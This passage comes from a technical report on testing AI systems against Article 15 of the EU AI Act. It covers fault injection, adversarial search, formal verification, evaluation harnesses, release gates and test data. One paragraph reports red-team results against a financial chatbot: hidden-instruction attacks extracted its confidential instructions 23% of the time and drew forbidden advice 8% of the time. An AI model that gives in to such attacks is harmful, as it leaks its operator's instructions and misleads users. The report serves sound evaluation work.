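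Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that researchers no longer need to collect real-world images with such shifts. That may be reasonable for ranking models in research, but it goes too far for a product, given their own results for fog and night. A provider also has to declare the level its model reaches, and a correlation only concerns the order of the models. Even if the correlation were perfect, every model could lose 5 points in artificial fog and 25 in real fog.

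*Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) found that some sets of corruptions predict robustness to natural shifts much better than others. A sensible approach is to use synthetic corruptions to find weaknesses and measure how fast performance declines, then check the important conditions against at least a small sample of real data.

### Fault injection and fallback tests

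Fault injection means deliberately breaking part of the complete system and observing what happens. For the ward monitor, testers would unplug a sensor, freeze a signal at its last value, swap two patients' data streams, cut the network and fill the server's memory. For each trial, they should record whether the system detected the fault, how it responded, how long it took, and whether the staff received a message they could act on.

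A frozen sensor is more dangerous than an unplugged one. Software can easily detect an unplugged sensor because it sends nothing, but a frozen sensor keeps sending a healthy heart rate. A manufacturer that tests only with unplugged sensors could report perfect fault detection and still miss frozen ones.

Where the system should hand over to a person, ISO/IEC suggests assessing whether it detects the condition that should trigger the handover. Accuracy is the wrong measure in this case. Suppose the monitor recognises 95% of readings with a failed sensor and passes them to a nurse. Of the 200 such readings in every 10,000, the system answers only 10 itself. At 61% accuracy, it gets about 4 of those wrong, compared with 78 before, even though the model has not improved.

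A monitor that hands over to nurses when it suspects a fault can also call them needlessly. If it wrongly suspects a fault in 1% of the other 9,800 readings, nurses get 98 needless calls. A provider should therefore report the false-handover rate next to the detection rate, and test whether nurses on a real shift respond in time.

AESIA advises running these tests on matching hardware. Companies often convert a model to less precise arithmetic so that it runs faster on a small device, and ISO/IEC calls for assessing whether the model still meets the thresholds it met before such a change.

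Fault injection shows directly how the whole system handles a fault. It can't cover faults that nobody has thought of, and a simulated fault may be cleaner than a real one, such as a partly broken cable.

### Worst-case input search

The tests described so far use typical examples of each condition. A worst-case search looks for the most harmful example within a limit. For images, the limit is usually a maximum change ε (epsilon) to each pixel value, often as small as 1 or 4 steps on a 255-step scale.

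The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a correctly classified image and calculates how a small change in each pixel would affect the model's error. It changes every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error, reduces any total change larger than ε to ε, and repeats. Since the search can get stuck, testers restart it from many random points. Accuracy under attack is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly at the end.

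Article 15 covers deliberate attacks in its cybersecurity paragraph, but testers can use the same search to measure robustness if they limit it to natural variation. For an image system, they can search over brightness, camera angle and blur within the ranges that occur in use, instead of changing pixels freely. A grid of tests that tries brightness at 80% and 120% might miss a failure at 87% combined with a three-degree tilt, which the search could find.

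A search that finds a failure proves that one exists and provides an example, but a search that finds none proves very little, because it tried only some inputs and the claim of robustness covers all of them. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) says that concluding from a failed attack that the model is robust "confuses failure of a heuristic search with a universal quantifier". For one test problem in Kaulen and colleagues' competition, the designers hid failures in small networks so that methods like PGD would have difficulty finding them.

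### Formal verification

Formal verification tries to close that gap with a proof. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) defines the task as deciding whether a model f satisfies a property ψ that its output should have, so that ψ(f(x)) holds for every x in a set of inputs X. The most common property is local robustness, which means the model gives the same correct answer for every input within distance ε of a test input.

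There are far too many inputs to try them all, so most tools calculate with ranges. Suppose one unit of a network computes 2a − b, where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. The result must lie between 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 and 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1. If an alarm sounds whenever the result is above 0.4, it will sound for every input in that region. In a deep network, the ranges grow wider with each layer until they are too wide to prove anything. The tool then splits the region into smaller pieces and checks each one, which can take exponentially long.

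Another approach is to build the model so that a small change in the input can't change the output much. If the output never changes by more than K times the change in the input, where K is called a Lipschitz constant, then an input whose score is a distance s from the decision boundary keeps its classification under any change smaller than s / K. A third technique, randomised smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer, but its guarantee holds only with a certain probability.

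Verification gives a lower bound on a model's worst-case accuracy, and attacks give an upper bound. Suppose a model classifies 940 of 1,000 images correctly. An attack finds a failure near 200 of these, and a verifier proves another 600 stable. The remaining 140 are undecided. Certified accuracy is 60%, accuracy under attack is 74%, and the true worst-case accuracy is between them.

Every year, research teams enter their verification tools in a competition called VNN-COMP. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. In 2025 the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 2,575 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,493 and finding a counterexample in 1,082. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition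 (VNN-COMP 2026)* that it won again in 2026, ahead of twelve other tools.

The size of the networks makes the results look better than they are. One family of networks in the 2025 competition had up to 68 million parameters, but only five inputs could vary. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models and many image models, are much harder to verify. The two in the competition had fewer than 80,000 parameters each and classified only about 60% of small photographs correctly. The task was to prove stability against changes of 1/255 per pixel value. In a problem about a moving camera, the camera moved about a hundredth of a millimetre.

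Models built for certification have grown much larger. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, trained Lipschitz-limited networks with one to two billion parameters on ImageNet and raised certified accuracy by up to 8 percentage points over earlier networks of this kind. Their guarantee covers changes up to a total size of 1, measured as the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes. A change of that size, spread evenly over an image with 150,528 pixel values between 0 and 1, is 0.0026 per value, less than one step on a 0–255 scale. A provider can't apply the method to a finished model because the guarantee depends on the architecture.

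Even a correct proof applies to an idealised network, whereas real computers round numbers. The 2025 organisers found counterexamples that worked on one machine and failed on another. Allowing for a rounding error of one millionth raised the number of wrong or unsupported answers from 2 to 20 for one tool and from 5 to 17 for another. The 2026 rules are stricter about what counts as a counterexample, but Ladner and colleagues concede that borderline cases still depend on the software that runs the network. Verifying the program code itself would solve this, but according to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), networks of 64 to 512 neurons are already at the limit of the available tools.

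A verified property may also cover only a small part of what matters. In *Vancomycert* (2026), researchers trained a network for a drug-delivery system to satisfy a formal safety specification. They did not evaluate how well the network performs in other respects, because they aimed to show that the method works. They also warn that a bug in the verification software could invalidate the proof.

For a provider, formal verification is most useful for small networks with few inputs and clear limits, such as a controller that must never exceed a maximum dose. It helps little with changes such as an older scanner or a different ward, because nobody can specify exactly which images these would produce. Some researchers train a second network to generate the natural variations and verify both networks together, but the proof's value then depends on how accurately the second network reproduces those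 variations.

### Statistical estimation of failure rates

A provider can estimate how often a system fails instead of proving that it never does. The provider describes the disturbances as a probability distribution, for instance noise in which each strength is as common as it is on real wards, then draws n random cases from it and counts the failures. The estimated failure rate is the number of failures divided by n, and the system passes if this is below a limit set beforehand. The required n depends on the confidence interval the provider needs.

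Plain sampling is slow when failures are rare. If one case in a million fails, a tester needs several million runs to see a few failures. Multi-level splitting finds rare failures in stages. The program draws 1,000 random disturbances, keeps the 100 that push the model closest to a wrong answer, generates 1,000 new variations around those, and repeats. If it takes six stages to reach failure, and one case in ten survives each stage, the probability of failure is about 0.1⁶, or one in a million, and the search takes about 6,000 runs.

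ISO/IEC notes that such methods, unlike formal proofs, give no guarantee, but they can explore the entire input space and produce counterexamples. They also work on large models that current verifiers cannot handle.

The weakness of weighted accuracy is that it depends on an assumed distribution of corruptions. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) makes the general point that nobody can be certain how often corruptions occur in the real world. If the ward monitor's sensors fail in 6% of readings instead of 2%, with correspondingly fewer clean readings, its weighted accuracy drops from 92.9% to 91.5%, and errors during sensor failure triple from 78 to 234 per 10,000 readings. A provider should state where its frequencies come from and show how the result changes if they are wrong.

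### The ISO/IEC 24029 series

The series covers most of these methods, in three parts of different standing.

| Part | Contribution | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overview of statistical, formal and empirical methods | Technical report since 2021; adopted in Europe in December 2023 |
| 2 | How to select, apply and manage formal methods | International standard since summer 2023 |
| 3 | How to select, apply and manage statistical methods | Draft; voting closed in April 2026 |

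Part 1, whose European edition is CEN/CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023), is background reading. Its empirical methods are field trials, testing after the event and benchmarking, and an annex covers ways to disturb data. Part 2, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), covers proofs, so it is most useful for small networks and precisely defined regions.

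Part 3 is the most useful for ordinary products, although it may still change. The vote on the draft closed on 28 April 2026, according to the project entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*. Part 3 repeats the phrase "under any circumstances" that Tamponi and colleagues criticised in Part 1, but then requires the organisation to define the domain of use and the conditions it is testing. It sets no numerical thresholds. It also warns that two of its more theoretical measures, based on the separability of data and the curvature of a model's output, can only help to compare models and should not be used as absolute scores.

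### Does robustness cost accuracy?

The disputed trade-off between robustness and accuracy seems to depend on the kind of robustness.

The evidence that making a model more robust can lower its accuracy is strongest for adversarial training, in which developers train the model on worst-case inputs. Taori and colleagues tested such models on video, scoring each clip by the worst of several nearly identical frames. The adversarially trained models were on average 6.7 points more accurate on those frames than ordinary models with the same clean accuracy. But the training had lowered their clean accuracy so much that adversarially trained versions of one common network were still 8.5 points less accurate on the worst frames than the same network with ordinary training.

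One explanation is that some patterns in images are informative but fragile. A faint texture may predict a disease well but vanish when the pixels change slightly. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports that such patterns are common in medical images. A model that learns to ignore them becomes more robust to attacks but loses useful information. The study also tests the models on blurred, noisy and compressed images, because a pattern that an attacker can destroy may well survive an ordinary change of scanner.

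The conflict is milder for random corruptions, and *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* cites several training methods that reduce it. More varied training data can avoid the conflict. In Taori and colleagues' experiments, only such data helped against several natural shifts, and the best model trained this way was also highly accurate on the original photographs. However, 300 million extra training images only cut its accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 percentage points.

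Hu and colleagues improved clean and certified accuracy together, compared with earlier certifiable networks. This does not refute the trade-off between the two, because certifiable models have long performed poorly on large image collections compared with ordinary networks. Better methods can evidently reduce this loss of accuracy, and nobody has shown that some loss must always remain.

Suppose retraining the ward monitor raises its accuracy during sensor failure from 61% to 75% but lowers its clean accuracy from 94% to 93.5%. Per 10,000 readings, the monitor then makes 28 fewer errors during sensor failure and 45 more on clean inputs, so the weighted average falls slightly. The retraining is still worthwhile if an error during sensor failure does more than 1.6 times as much harm as one in normal operation. That is plausible if the nurses have no other reading to check against, but a reliable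 handover would prevent most of those errors without lowering clean accuracy.

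## How is an evaluation harness built so that its results count as evidence?

A test result counts as evidence if someone outside the company can find out what the provider tested, on which data and against which limit, and can check the calculations. After an ordinary test run, much of this information exists only in an engineer's memory. A harness for Article 15 has to record all of it so that an outsider can still check the result years later.

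Building an evaluation harness starts with stating a claim, before anyone chooses a testing tool. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) say that a claim names the system, the behaviour it must maintain, the conditions, and the criterion for accepting a result. They derived 43 requirements for robustness audits from 74 publications and asked 128 practitioners to rate them. About 81% of the ratings were favourable. The survey shows what practitioners consider relevant, but nobody has yet tried the requirements in a real audit.

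For example, the maker of the software that marks tumours on chest scans wants to declare that version 4.2 finds at least 90% of lung tumours larger than 6 mm in adults, on scans from four named scanner models.

### A register of claims

The maker enters the claim as one line in a register before running the test:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Line | L-012, entered 3 March 2027 |
| Legal provision | Article 15(1) and 15(3) |
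| Risk | R-07: the software misses a tumour and treatment starts late |
| Metric | Sensitivity; a scan without an answer counts as a miss |
| Threshold | 90%, which the lower end of the 95% confidence interval must reach |
| Reason for the threshold | Document J-03, decision of the clinical panel |
| Test | T-12, on test set CT-5 |
| Responsible | Head of clinical validation |

A spreadsheet is good enough for linking risks, tests and legal provisions. A reader must be able to trace a risk to the test that covers it, and a failed test back to the risk and the legal provision. This makes it easy to find risks that lack test evidence, as well as tests that address no listed risk and may have been included only because they were easy to run.

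Larger providers may want a register that software can read. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues, 2026) proposes using OSCAL, a format that the US standards institute NIST developed for cybersecurity controls. The paper adds 16 fields for AI, including the metric, the threshold and its source, links to the risk and its treatment, the criterion for accepting the remaining risk, and a reference to any consultation behind the decision. Cilla Ugarte founded the company that maintains the accompanying software.

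The reason entered in a justification field can still be weak. In their credit-scoring example, the rate for one sex must be at least 0.8 times the rate for the other, and the field cites the "Four-Fifths Rule", an American guideline on hiring. An assessor could fairly question whether that guideline is relevant to European loans. The register entry should therefore point to a document that justifies the threshold based on the system's intended purpose.

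### Test data

Test set CT-5 contains 800 scans with one tumour each and 2,000 with none. For each scan, the maker records the hospital, the scanner, the date, who marked the tumour, and how the doctors settled disagreements. Without these details, an assessor can't judge whether the scans resemble those that customers will take.

The maker then freezes the set and calculates its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character of the data. If a doctor later corrects one label, the corrected set gets a new version number and a new hash.

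Hashes also help keep training and test data apart. In an example from AESIA, the provider of a system that detects false complaints hashes every text to ensure that none occurs in more than one data set. Hashing finds only exact copies. Two scans of the same patient, taken a week apart, have different hashes, so the maker of the scan software also has to split its data by patient.

Developers shouldn't be able to open the test scans. Usually, a separate account runs the tests, returns the scores and logs every run. Developers can still learn something from the scores, so if a team tests thirty versions on CT-5 and releases the best one, part of its result is due to luck. The log doesn't prevent this, but it lets an assessor see how many versions the team tested.

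### Running the system under each condition

An adapter is a small program that connects the harness to the system. It should send scans through the same network interface a hospital uses and read the marks from the same output a radiologist sees. The test then covers image compression, the model, the cut-off and the display together. The adapter should run the exact build the maker intends to release, and it can confirm the match by comparing hashes.

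The adapter also needs a rule for scans that produce no answer. Suppose the software marks 744 of the 800 tumours, misses 46, and returns nothing for the other 10 scans. If the harness drops those 10, sensitivity is 744 / 790, or 94.2%. If it counts them as misses, sensitivity is 744 / 800, or 93.0%. Either rule can be defensible, and dropping the scans can make sense if, for example, a radiologist reliably reads every unanswered one. But the maker has to choose the rule before seeing the result.

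Some components may belong to a supplier. Owotogbe and colleagues' survey of practitioners added one new requirement, which concerned such external components and brought the total to 44. The adapter should record the version of every outside service it calls. If the supplier doesn't reveal a version, the adapter should record the date and time of the call and mark the version as unknown.

Condition generators are programs that make noisy, blurred or incomplete inputs from clean ones. They need version numbers and a fixed seed (the starting number for a random-number generator) so that a later run can reproduce the same noise. They can also contain serious errors. If the maker specifies noise with a standard deviation of 10 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, and a programmer divides by 255 twice, the noise almost disappears. The software then passes a robustness test on practically clean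 images. Measuring the difference between the clean and altered images catches this mistake.

The metric code, which turns raw outputs into scores, needs its own tests. One test might contain ten tumours, nine of which the software found, and the code must return a sensitivity of 0.9. Another might contain a patient group with no tumours, where sensitivity is undefined. Code that returns 0 or 1 for that group will distort any average that includes it.

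### The run record

After each run, the harness writes a run record. A shortened one for the claim about sensitivity might look like this:

```
run:             2027-06-14-03
register line:   L-012, entered 2027-03-03, sha256 9c41...
system:          scan software 4.2, build sha256 7be0...
harness:         2.8, commit 51fa..., uncommitted changes: none
test set:        CT-5, sha256 e83d...
condition:       clean scans
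seed:            20270614
environment:     container sha256 04aa..., GPU model and driver
scans:           800 planned, 800 run, 10 without an answer
tumours found:   744
sensitivity:     0.930
lower bound:     0.914 (Wilson method, one-sided 95%)
threshold:       0.900
result:          pass
earlier runs:    2027-05-20-01, version 4.1, fail
raw outputs:     sha256 c2d9...
previous record: sha256 1f06...
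```

"sha256" is a common method for calculating hashes. The lower bound allows for the chance that these 800 scans happened to be easy. The container is a packaged copy of the operating environment, including every program library in the version used.

The raw outputs matter more than the scores. An assessor who has the software's answer for every scan can recalculate sensitivity, break it down by hospital, or apply a different rule to the ten unanswered scans, none of which is possible with only the score of 0.930.

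Software can collect most of these fields automatically. The program by Cilla Ugarte and colleagues wraps around the code that trains or runs a model, and records hashes of the data and model, a list of all software components, and the hardware. They tried it on a published model that outlines 105 anatomical structures on CT scans. The program listed 47 components that the main library depended on, and produced 37 rows of results for different patient groups. The trial shows that the recording works with a third party's model, but it isn't evidence of the model's accuracy, because the paper prints none of the 37 results.

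### Fixing the threshold and protecting the records

Article 9 requires metrics and thresholds to be "prior defined", so the provider needs to prove when it defined them. The date in a version-control system such as Git is weak proof, because whoever makes the entry can set it. On the day it defines them, the provider can send a hash of the register to an independent time-stamping service or to its notified body. The recipient learns nothing about the register's contents but can later confirm that they existed on that date.

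The records need similar protection. In the example, each record contains the hash of the previous record. If someone changes the failed run of 20 May to a pass, that record's hash no longer matches the one stored in the next record. Someone who controls the whole store could still recalculate every later hash, so the maker should also send the latest hash to an outsider at regular intervals.

The law doesn't require any of these measures. Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically while in use, but, as *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) points out, it doesn't require those logs to be tamper-evident. For test reports, Annex IV requires a date and a signature. A hash chain is worthwhile mainly because it helps show a sceptical investigator whether the records have been altered, and it is easy to set up.

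Article 18 requires the provider to keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. AESIA (2025), which produced its guides in a trial with twelve high-risk systems from Spanish companies, advises protecting the documentation against loss and unauthorised alteration. It describes a provider that deposits the access details of its backup with a notary. A list of library versions from 2027 may be useless in 2037 if nobody distributes those libraries any more, so the provider should store the container itself.

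### The release gate

A release gate is a program that checks the records and blocks a new version if anything is missing or below its threshold:

```
function release_gate(build, register, store):
    problems = []
    if the hash chain in store is broken:
        add "records altered" to problems

    for each line in register:
        runs = all runs in store for this line and this build
        if runs is empty:
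            add "no test of this exact build" to problems
        for each run in runs:
            if line was entered after run started:
                add "threshold came after the test" to problems
            if run.test_set_hash != line.test_set_hash:
                add "wrong test data" to problems
            if run.harness has uncommitted changes:
                add "unrecorded harness code" to problems
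            if run.scans_run != run.scans_planned:
                add "incomplete run" to problems
            if run.lower_bound < line.threshold:
                add "below threshold" to problems

    if problems is empty: return "ready for signature"
    otherwise: return "blocked", problems
```

The gate checks every run of a build, because if it checked only the latest, a team could repeat a failed test until random variation produced a pass. If a run fails for a reason unrelated to the system being tested, such as a full disk, a named person can set it aside with a written explanation. The run and the explanation both stay in the store.

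Most of the gate's conditions reject results for reasons other than low accuracy, such as a good score that came from the wrong build or covers only half the test set. Even when the gate finds no problem, it outputs only "ready for signature", because a person still has to judge whether the claims in the register are the right ones.

### A report in the order of Annex IV

An assessor reads the technical documentation with Annex IV in hand, so the test report should follow its numbering:

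| Annex IV | From the harness |
|---|---|
| 1(a), 1(c) | Version tested, its predecessor, and versions of components |
| 1(e), 2(c) | Intended hardware, and computing resources used in testing |
| 2(b) | Trade-offs, with results for the rejected alternative |
| 2(g) | Test procedures, description of the data, metrics, test logs, signed reports |
| 3 | Expected accuracy overall and by group; conditions in which performance drops |
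| 4 | Why these metrics suit the system |
| 5 | The register's links to the risk file |
| 6 | Changes between versions, with results before and after |
| 7 | Standards applied, or the provider's own solution in detail |

In the European Commission's text of the annex, point 7 requires a provider that has applied no harmonised standards to describe in detail the solutions it adopted instead, and to list any other standards it used. Until the Commission cites standards on accuracy and robustness, the file should therefore describe the harness as well as report its results.

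The software can generate the tables, but the person responsible has to sign the report. The first page should list every failed run, every run that someone set aside, and every known gap, because a signature means little if the signatory saw only the passing results.

The report for version 4.2 would give a measured sensitivity of 93.0% with a lower bound of 91.4%. In the instructions for use, the maker could declare that hospitals can expect a sensitivity of at least 90%, and give the measured figure alongside. Declaring only 93% would be risky, because a hospital with slightly harder scans would get a lower sensitivity.

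An assessor may want more than the report. Owotogbe and colleagues distinguish black-box access, which only lets the auditor submit inputs and see outputs, from white-box access to the model's parameters and "outside-the-box" access to code, data and internal results. The run records support outside-the-box access. The adapter makes black-box access easy to provide, since a notified body that demands further tests can send its own scans through it.

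### Testing the harness

A harness is software, so it has faults. EleutherAI's *Releases*, the change history of a widely used test program for language models, records that the score on a set of maths problems in English rose from 0 to 50% after a correction to the code that extracts the answer from the model's text, although the model had not improved. In another program, Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute recently fixed a function that left out some cases when reading logs. People tend to question a score of 0%, but they would probably not notice a fault that moves a result from 88% to 91%.

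**Known-answer cases.** The maker prepares a small set of outputs by hand, calculates the correct scores on paper, and checks that the harness gives the same scores after every change to its code. The set should include awkward cases, such as an empty answer, two marks on one tumour, or a file with an unexpected name.

**Deliberately broken systems.** The maker connects systems that ought to fail and checks that the gate blocks each one:

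| Broken system | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Always answers "no tumour" | Sensitivity of 0%; blocked |
| Always answers "tumour" | Sensitivity of 100%, specificity of 0%; blocked |
| Version 4.2, but crashes on every tenth scan | Sensitivity of about 84%; blocked |
| Version 4.1 under the name 4.2 | Hash doesn't match the build; blocked |
| Assigns each answer to the next scan | Sensitivity far below 90%; blocked |

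The program that always answers "tumour" would pass line L-012, which contains only sensitivity, so the register needs another line with a minimum specificity.

In their credit-scoring example, Cilla Ugarte and colleagues check after training that classification accuracy reaches 70% and that the shares of men and women with a positive decision differ by less than 10 percentage points. In their data, 70% of people belong to the larger class, so a program that put everyone in that class would be right about 70% of the time. It would either just pass or just miss the first check, and it would pass the second because it treats men and women identically. Their model scored 79.5%, but the accuracy threshold could not reliably rule out a useless one. AESIA recommends comparing every system with trivial programs of this kind.

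Five repeat runs of version 4.2 on the same scans might find 744, 744, 743, 745 and 744 tumours. Small differences like these are normal, because graphics processors may add numbers in a different order each time. If the count varied between 730 and 750, the maker would have to look for a source of randomness without a fixed seed. That variation would also affect the outcome, because at 730 the lower bound is 89.5% and the software fails. Repeat runs measure only this variation, not how the software would do on other patients.

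To check the metric code, a colleague who has not seen it writes a second version from the written definition and applies it to the stored raw outputs. The two sets of scores should agree exactly. The credit-scoring paper shows why this is useful. Its results table gives a ratio of 0.818 between the sexes, which meets the minimum of 0.80. Its text gives rates of 35.16% for women and 27.68% for men, and a ratio of 0.787, which would fail. The two ratios may come from different parts of the data or count different outcomes as positive, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. A second calculation would have exposed the discrepancy before publication.

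### Governance-as-Code

*Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) is the most complete published attempt to automate such a process. It turns Articles 8 to 15 into 43 pass-or-fail checks, which run inside the automated pipeline that builds, tests and installs new versions of a company's software. Fifteen run before deployment and cover data and risks, fourteen run at the deployment gate and cover robustness and biased outputs, and fourteen run while the system is in use. Each result is stored with the number of the article it concerns, so an assessor can search for everything on Article 15.

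Paul and Nandy insist that a provider must declare and justify every threshold instead of hiding it in the code. For robustness they propose a formula:

τ_deploy = max(τ_floor, τ_baseline − δ)

τ_baseline is the level that the provider claims in its technical documentation, δ is the largest drop it will tolerate, and τ_floor is a minimum for the field, taken from a published benchmark or, once one exists, a harmonised standard. If a provider claims 95%, tolerates a drop of 3 points and faces a floor of 90%, the threshold is the higher of 90% and 92%, so 92%. The harness stores all three inputs with their sources, and an assessor can dispute each one.

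The formula improves on an unexplained number, but it lets a provider lower the threshold by claiming less. A claim of 91%, for example, would give a threshold of 90%. Only the floor protects against this, and nobody has published a suitable floor for most high-risk uses. Paul and Nandy mention HELM, but it is a general benchmark for language models and a poor guide to how a credit adviser or a tumour detector should perform. Their check that the threshold is above the floor adds little, since the formula already guarantees it.

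The tolerated drop also conflicts with the instructions for use, because a version that scores 92% passes even though the instructions list 95%. If each release supplies the baseline for the next, performance can fall from 95% to 92%, and then to the floor of 90%. A provider that uses the formula should fix the baseline at the figure in the assessed file and declare the level that the gate enforces.

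Paul and Nandy tested the framework on two company systems and compared it with a manual audit by lawyers and engineers. The first system was a chatbot that gives financial advice, draws on 84,000 documents and answers 12,000 questions a day. The framework found all eight problems that the manual audit had found, and took 18 hours of work instead of 72. People spent 14 of those 18 hours reviewing the failures. The framework also found all four problems in the second system, which writes marketing texts. Running the full set of pre-release checks added about 45 minutes to each release of the chatbot.

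The company rebuilt the chatbot's document collection every week without retesting. Over three rebuilds, the share of invented answers on a fixed set of 500 questions rose from 3.2% to 7.1%. The framework detected the first rebuild because the collection's hash had changed, even though the model was the same.

The eight-out-of-eight result is weaker evidence than it appears. The comparison covers only problems that the manual audit found, so it can't reveal any that both methods missed. The paper doesn't report the number of false alarms or the time needed to write and adapt the 43 checks. Paul and Nandy point out that two systems is a small sample, and that the "failures" depend on their own reading of the Act.

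The framework's nine robustness checks consist mainly of attacks, such as hidden instructions and attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden advice. Of 200 attacks on the chatbot, 23% extracted its confidential instructions and 8% produced forbidden advice. Article 15 treats such attacks as a cybersecurity matter, in paragraph 5. A provider that passed all nine checks would still have little evidence about how its system handles the faults, missing data and changed conditions in paragraph 4.

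The paper also falls short of its own standard. It reports that the attack results missed the threshold but doesn't give the threshold, the baseline, the tolerated drop or the floor. 7.1% of 500 questions is 35.5 answers, so that figure must be an average or an estimate. A run record with the raw counts would show which.

### Existing tools

The appliedAI Institute's open example, *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, is a good introduction for engineers. It matches common practices to the paragraphs of Article 15, using a hiring assistant as the example system. For instance, experiment tracking records the metrics and levels that paragraph 3 requires in the instructions for use, and monitoring supports compliance with paragraph 4. The example contains no thresholds, and some of the matches are loose. It lists containers as a means of redundancy, although two containers running the same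 model make the same mistakes.

General-purpose harnesses keep more detailed records. Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute created for language models, comes with over 200 ready-made tests. According to the institute's *inspect_ai.log*, its logs contain the version of the test code, whether that code had uncommitted changes, all package versions, and every input and output. If someone corrects a score, the log keeps the old value and can hold that person's name and reason. The log lists the test data's name, location and case numbers but no hash of its contents, so a changed label could go unnoticed. The log is also an ordinary file that anyone with write access can replace.

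The ready-made tests have version numbers too. The UK AI Security Institute's *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* describes a two-part number whose first part changes whenever an update could affect scores. In one update, the developers gave models more time for each task, so a newer model's higher score might have come from the extra time. A provider can use the same numbering for its own tests.

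The other well-known program, EleutherAI's *LM Evaluation Harness*, offers more than 60 benchmarks. EleutherAI's *Entry Points* shows that the harness saves four random seeds, the code version, the date and details of the computing environment. The harness can also test the benchmark code itself, but this is off by default. Two other options need attention when the harness is used as a gate. One restricts a run to the first few cases, which EleutherAI recommends only for trial runs, and the other reuses stored answers from an earlier run.

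A third program, Lighteval, does store hashes of the test examples. The sample result in Hugging Face's *Lighteval documentation* comes from a run that used only one of the data set's 1,319 questions, which shows why a gate should compare the number of cases planned with the number completed.

| Tool | Supplies | A provider must add |
|---|---|---|
| appliedAI Institute's example | A map from Article 15 to engineering practice | Claims, thresholds, test data, a gate |
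| Inspect | Detailed logs, history of corrections, test versions | Data hashes, a register, protected storage |
| LM Evaluation Harness | Benchmarks, seeds, outputs for each case | Tests for the intended purpose, a register, protected storage |
| Software by Cilla Ugarte and colleagues | Register format, hashes, component lists, pass or fail | Robustness conditions, thresholds that exclude useless models |
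| Framework by Paul and Nandy | Gate, threshold formula, results by article | Tests for paragraph 4, a justified floor |

Inspect and the LM Evaluation Harness are designed for language models, so the maker of the scan software would borrow their record format and write its own adapter. The hardest things to obtain will be 2,800 reliably labelled scans and a defensible reason for the 90% figure, neither of which it can download.

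## How much test data does a declared figure need?

The instructions for use must state the accuracy that a deployer can expect, but a test shows only how the system did on the cases in the test set. Suppose the maker of the melanoma tool tests it on 200 people with melanoma, and it detects the melanoma in 190 of them. If the maker then declares that the tool finds 95% of melanomas, it is making a claim about people whom nobody has tested.

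*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) calls these benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because a different sample of test cases would have given a different score. According to NIST's summary of this work, *New Report*, two language models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

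A declared figure is a claim about generalized accuracy, so the test cases must resemble those the system will handle in use, and there must be enough of them. A large test set can't make up for unrepresentative cases. For example, 100,000 photographs from a specialist clinic give a very precise accuracy figure for that clinic, but it may be a poor estimate of accuracy in mass screening.

### What makes test data representative

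Under Article 10(3) of the Act, test data must suit the intended purpose, be "sufficiently representative" and contain as few errors and gaps as possible. Article 10(4) adds that the data must take account of the particular geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the system is meant to be used. *PETLP* (2025), a paper on social media data in AI research, interprets the duty as applying to the statistical properties of the whole data set, so a few untypical records do not breach it.

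A provider therefore has to describe the expected users and conditions before it can judge the test set. For a recruitment tool, the guiding questions in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) include whether the test data reflect realistic applicant pools and job types. Test results on CVs from graduate trainees are poor evidence of how well a tool will work when a supermarket chain uses it to hire drivers.

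*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) gives a stricter rule, under which the test cases must contain all important inputs, in proportion to how often they occur in use. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) describes similar anticipated guidance for aviation, which calls for providers to check the proportions with goodness-of-fit tests.

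One such test is the chi-squared test. Suppose customers take 60% of their images with camera A, 30% with B and 10% with C, and the 500 test images split 350, 120 and 30. The expected numbers are 300, 150 and 50. The statistic adds up (actual − expected)² / expected for each camera, which gives 8.3 + 6 + 8 = 22.3. Chance alone would produce a value above 6.0 only 5% of the time, so the test set has the wrong mix of cameras. A low value would be weaker evidence that the test set is representative, because the test covers only characteristics that somebody recorded.

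Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues say that measurement involves two value judgements: which test set to use and how to estimate uncertainty. Developers usually build test sets by stratified sampling, which keeps the proportions of chosen characteristics the same in each part of the data. They have to decide which characteristics to use, and people who differ in other ways may be poorly represented.

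The number of combinations also grows quickly. Two sexes, six skin types and four age bands make 48 groups, so 200 melanomas would average about four per group. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues add that less obvious characteristics can matter, such as the device or the difficulty of the case. Splitting the data by patient gives a better estimate of performance on new patients, but it makes characteristics of single images harder to balance.

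### The interval around a score

A confidence interval gives a range of true values that fit the test result reasonably well. If many teams each drew a fresh test set and calculated a 95% interval, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true value. For a share p measured on n cases, the Wilson interval is:

(p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n)

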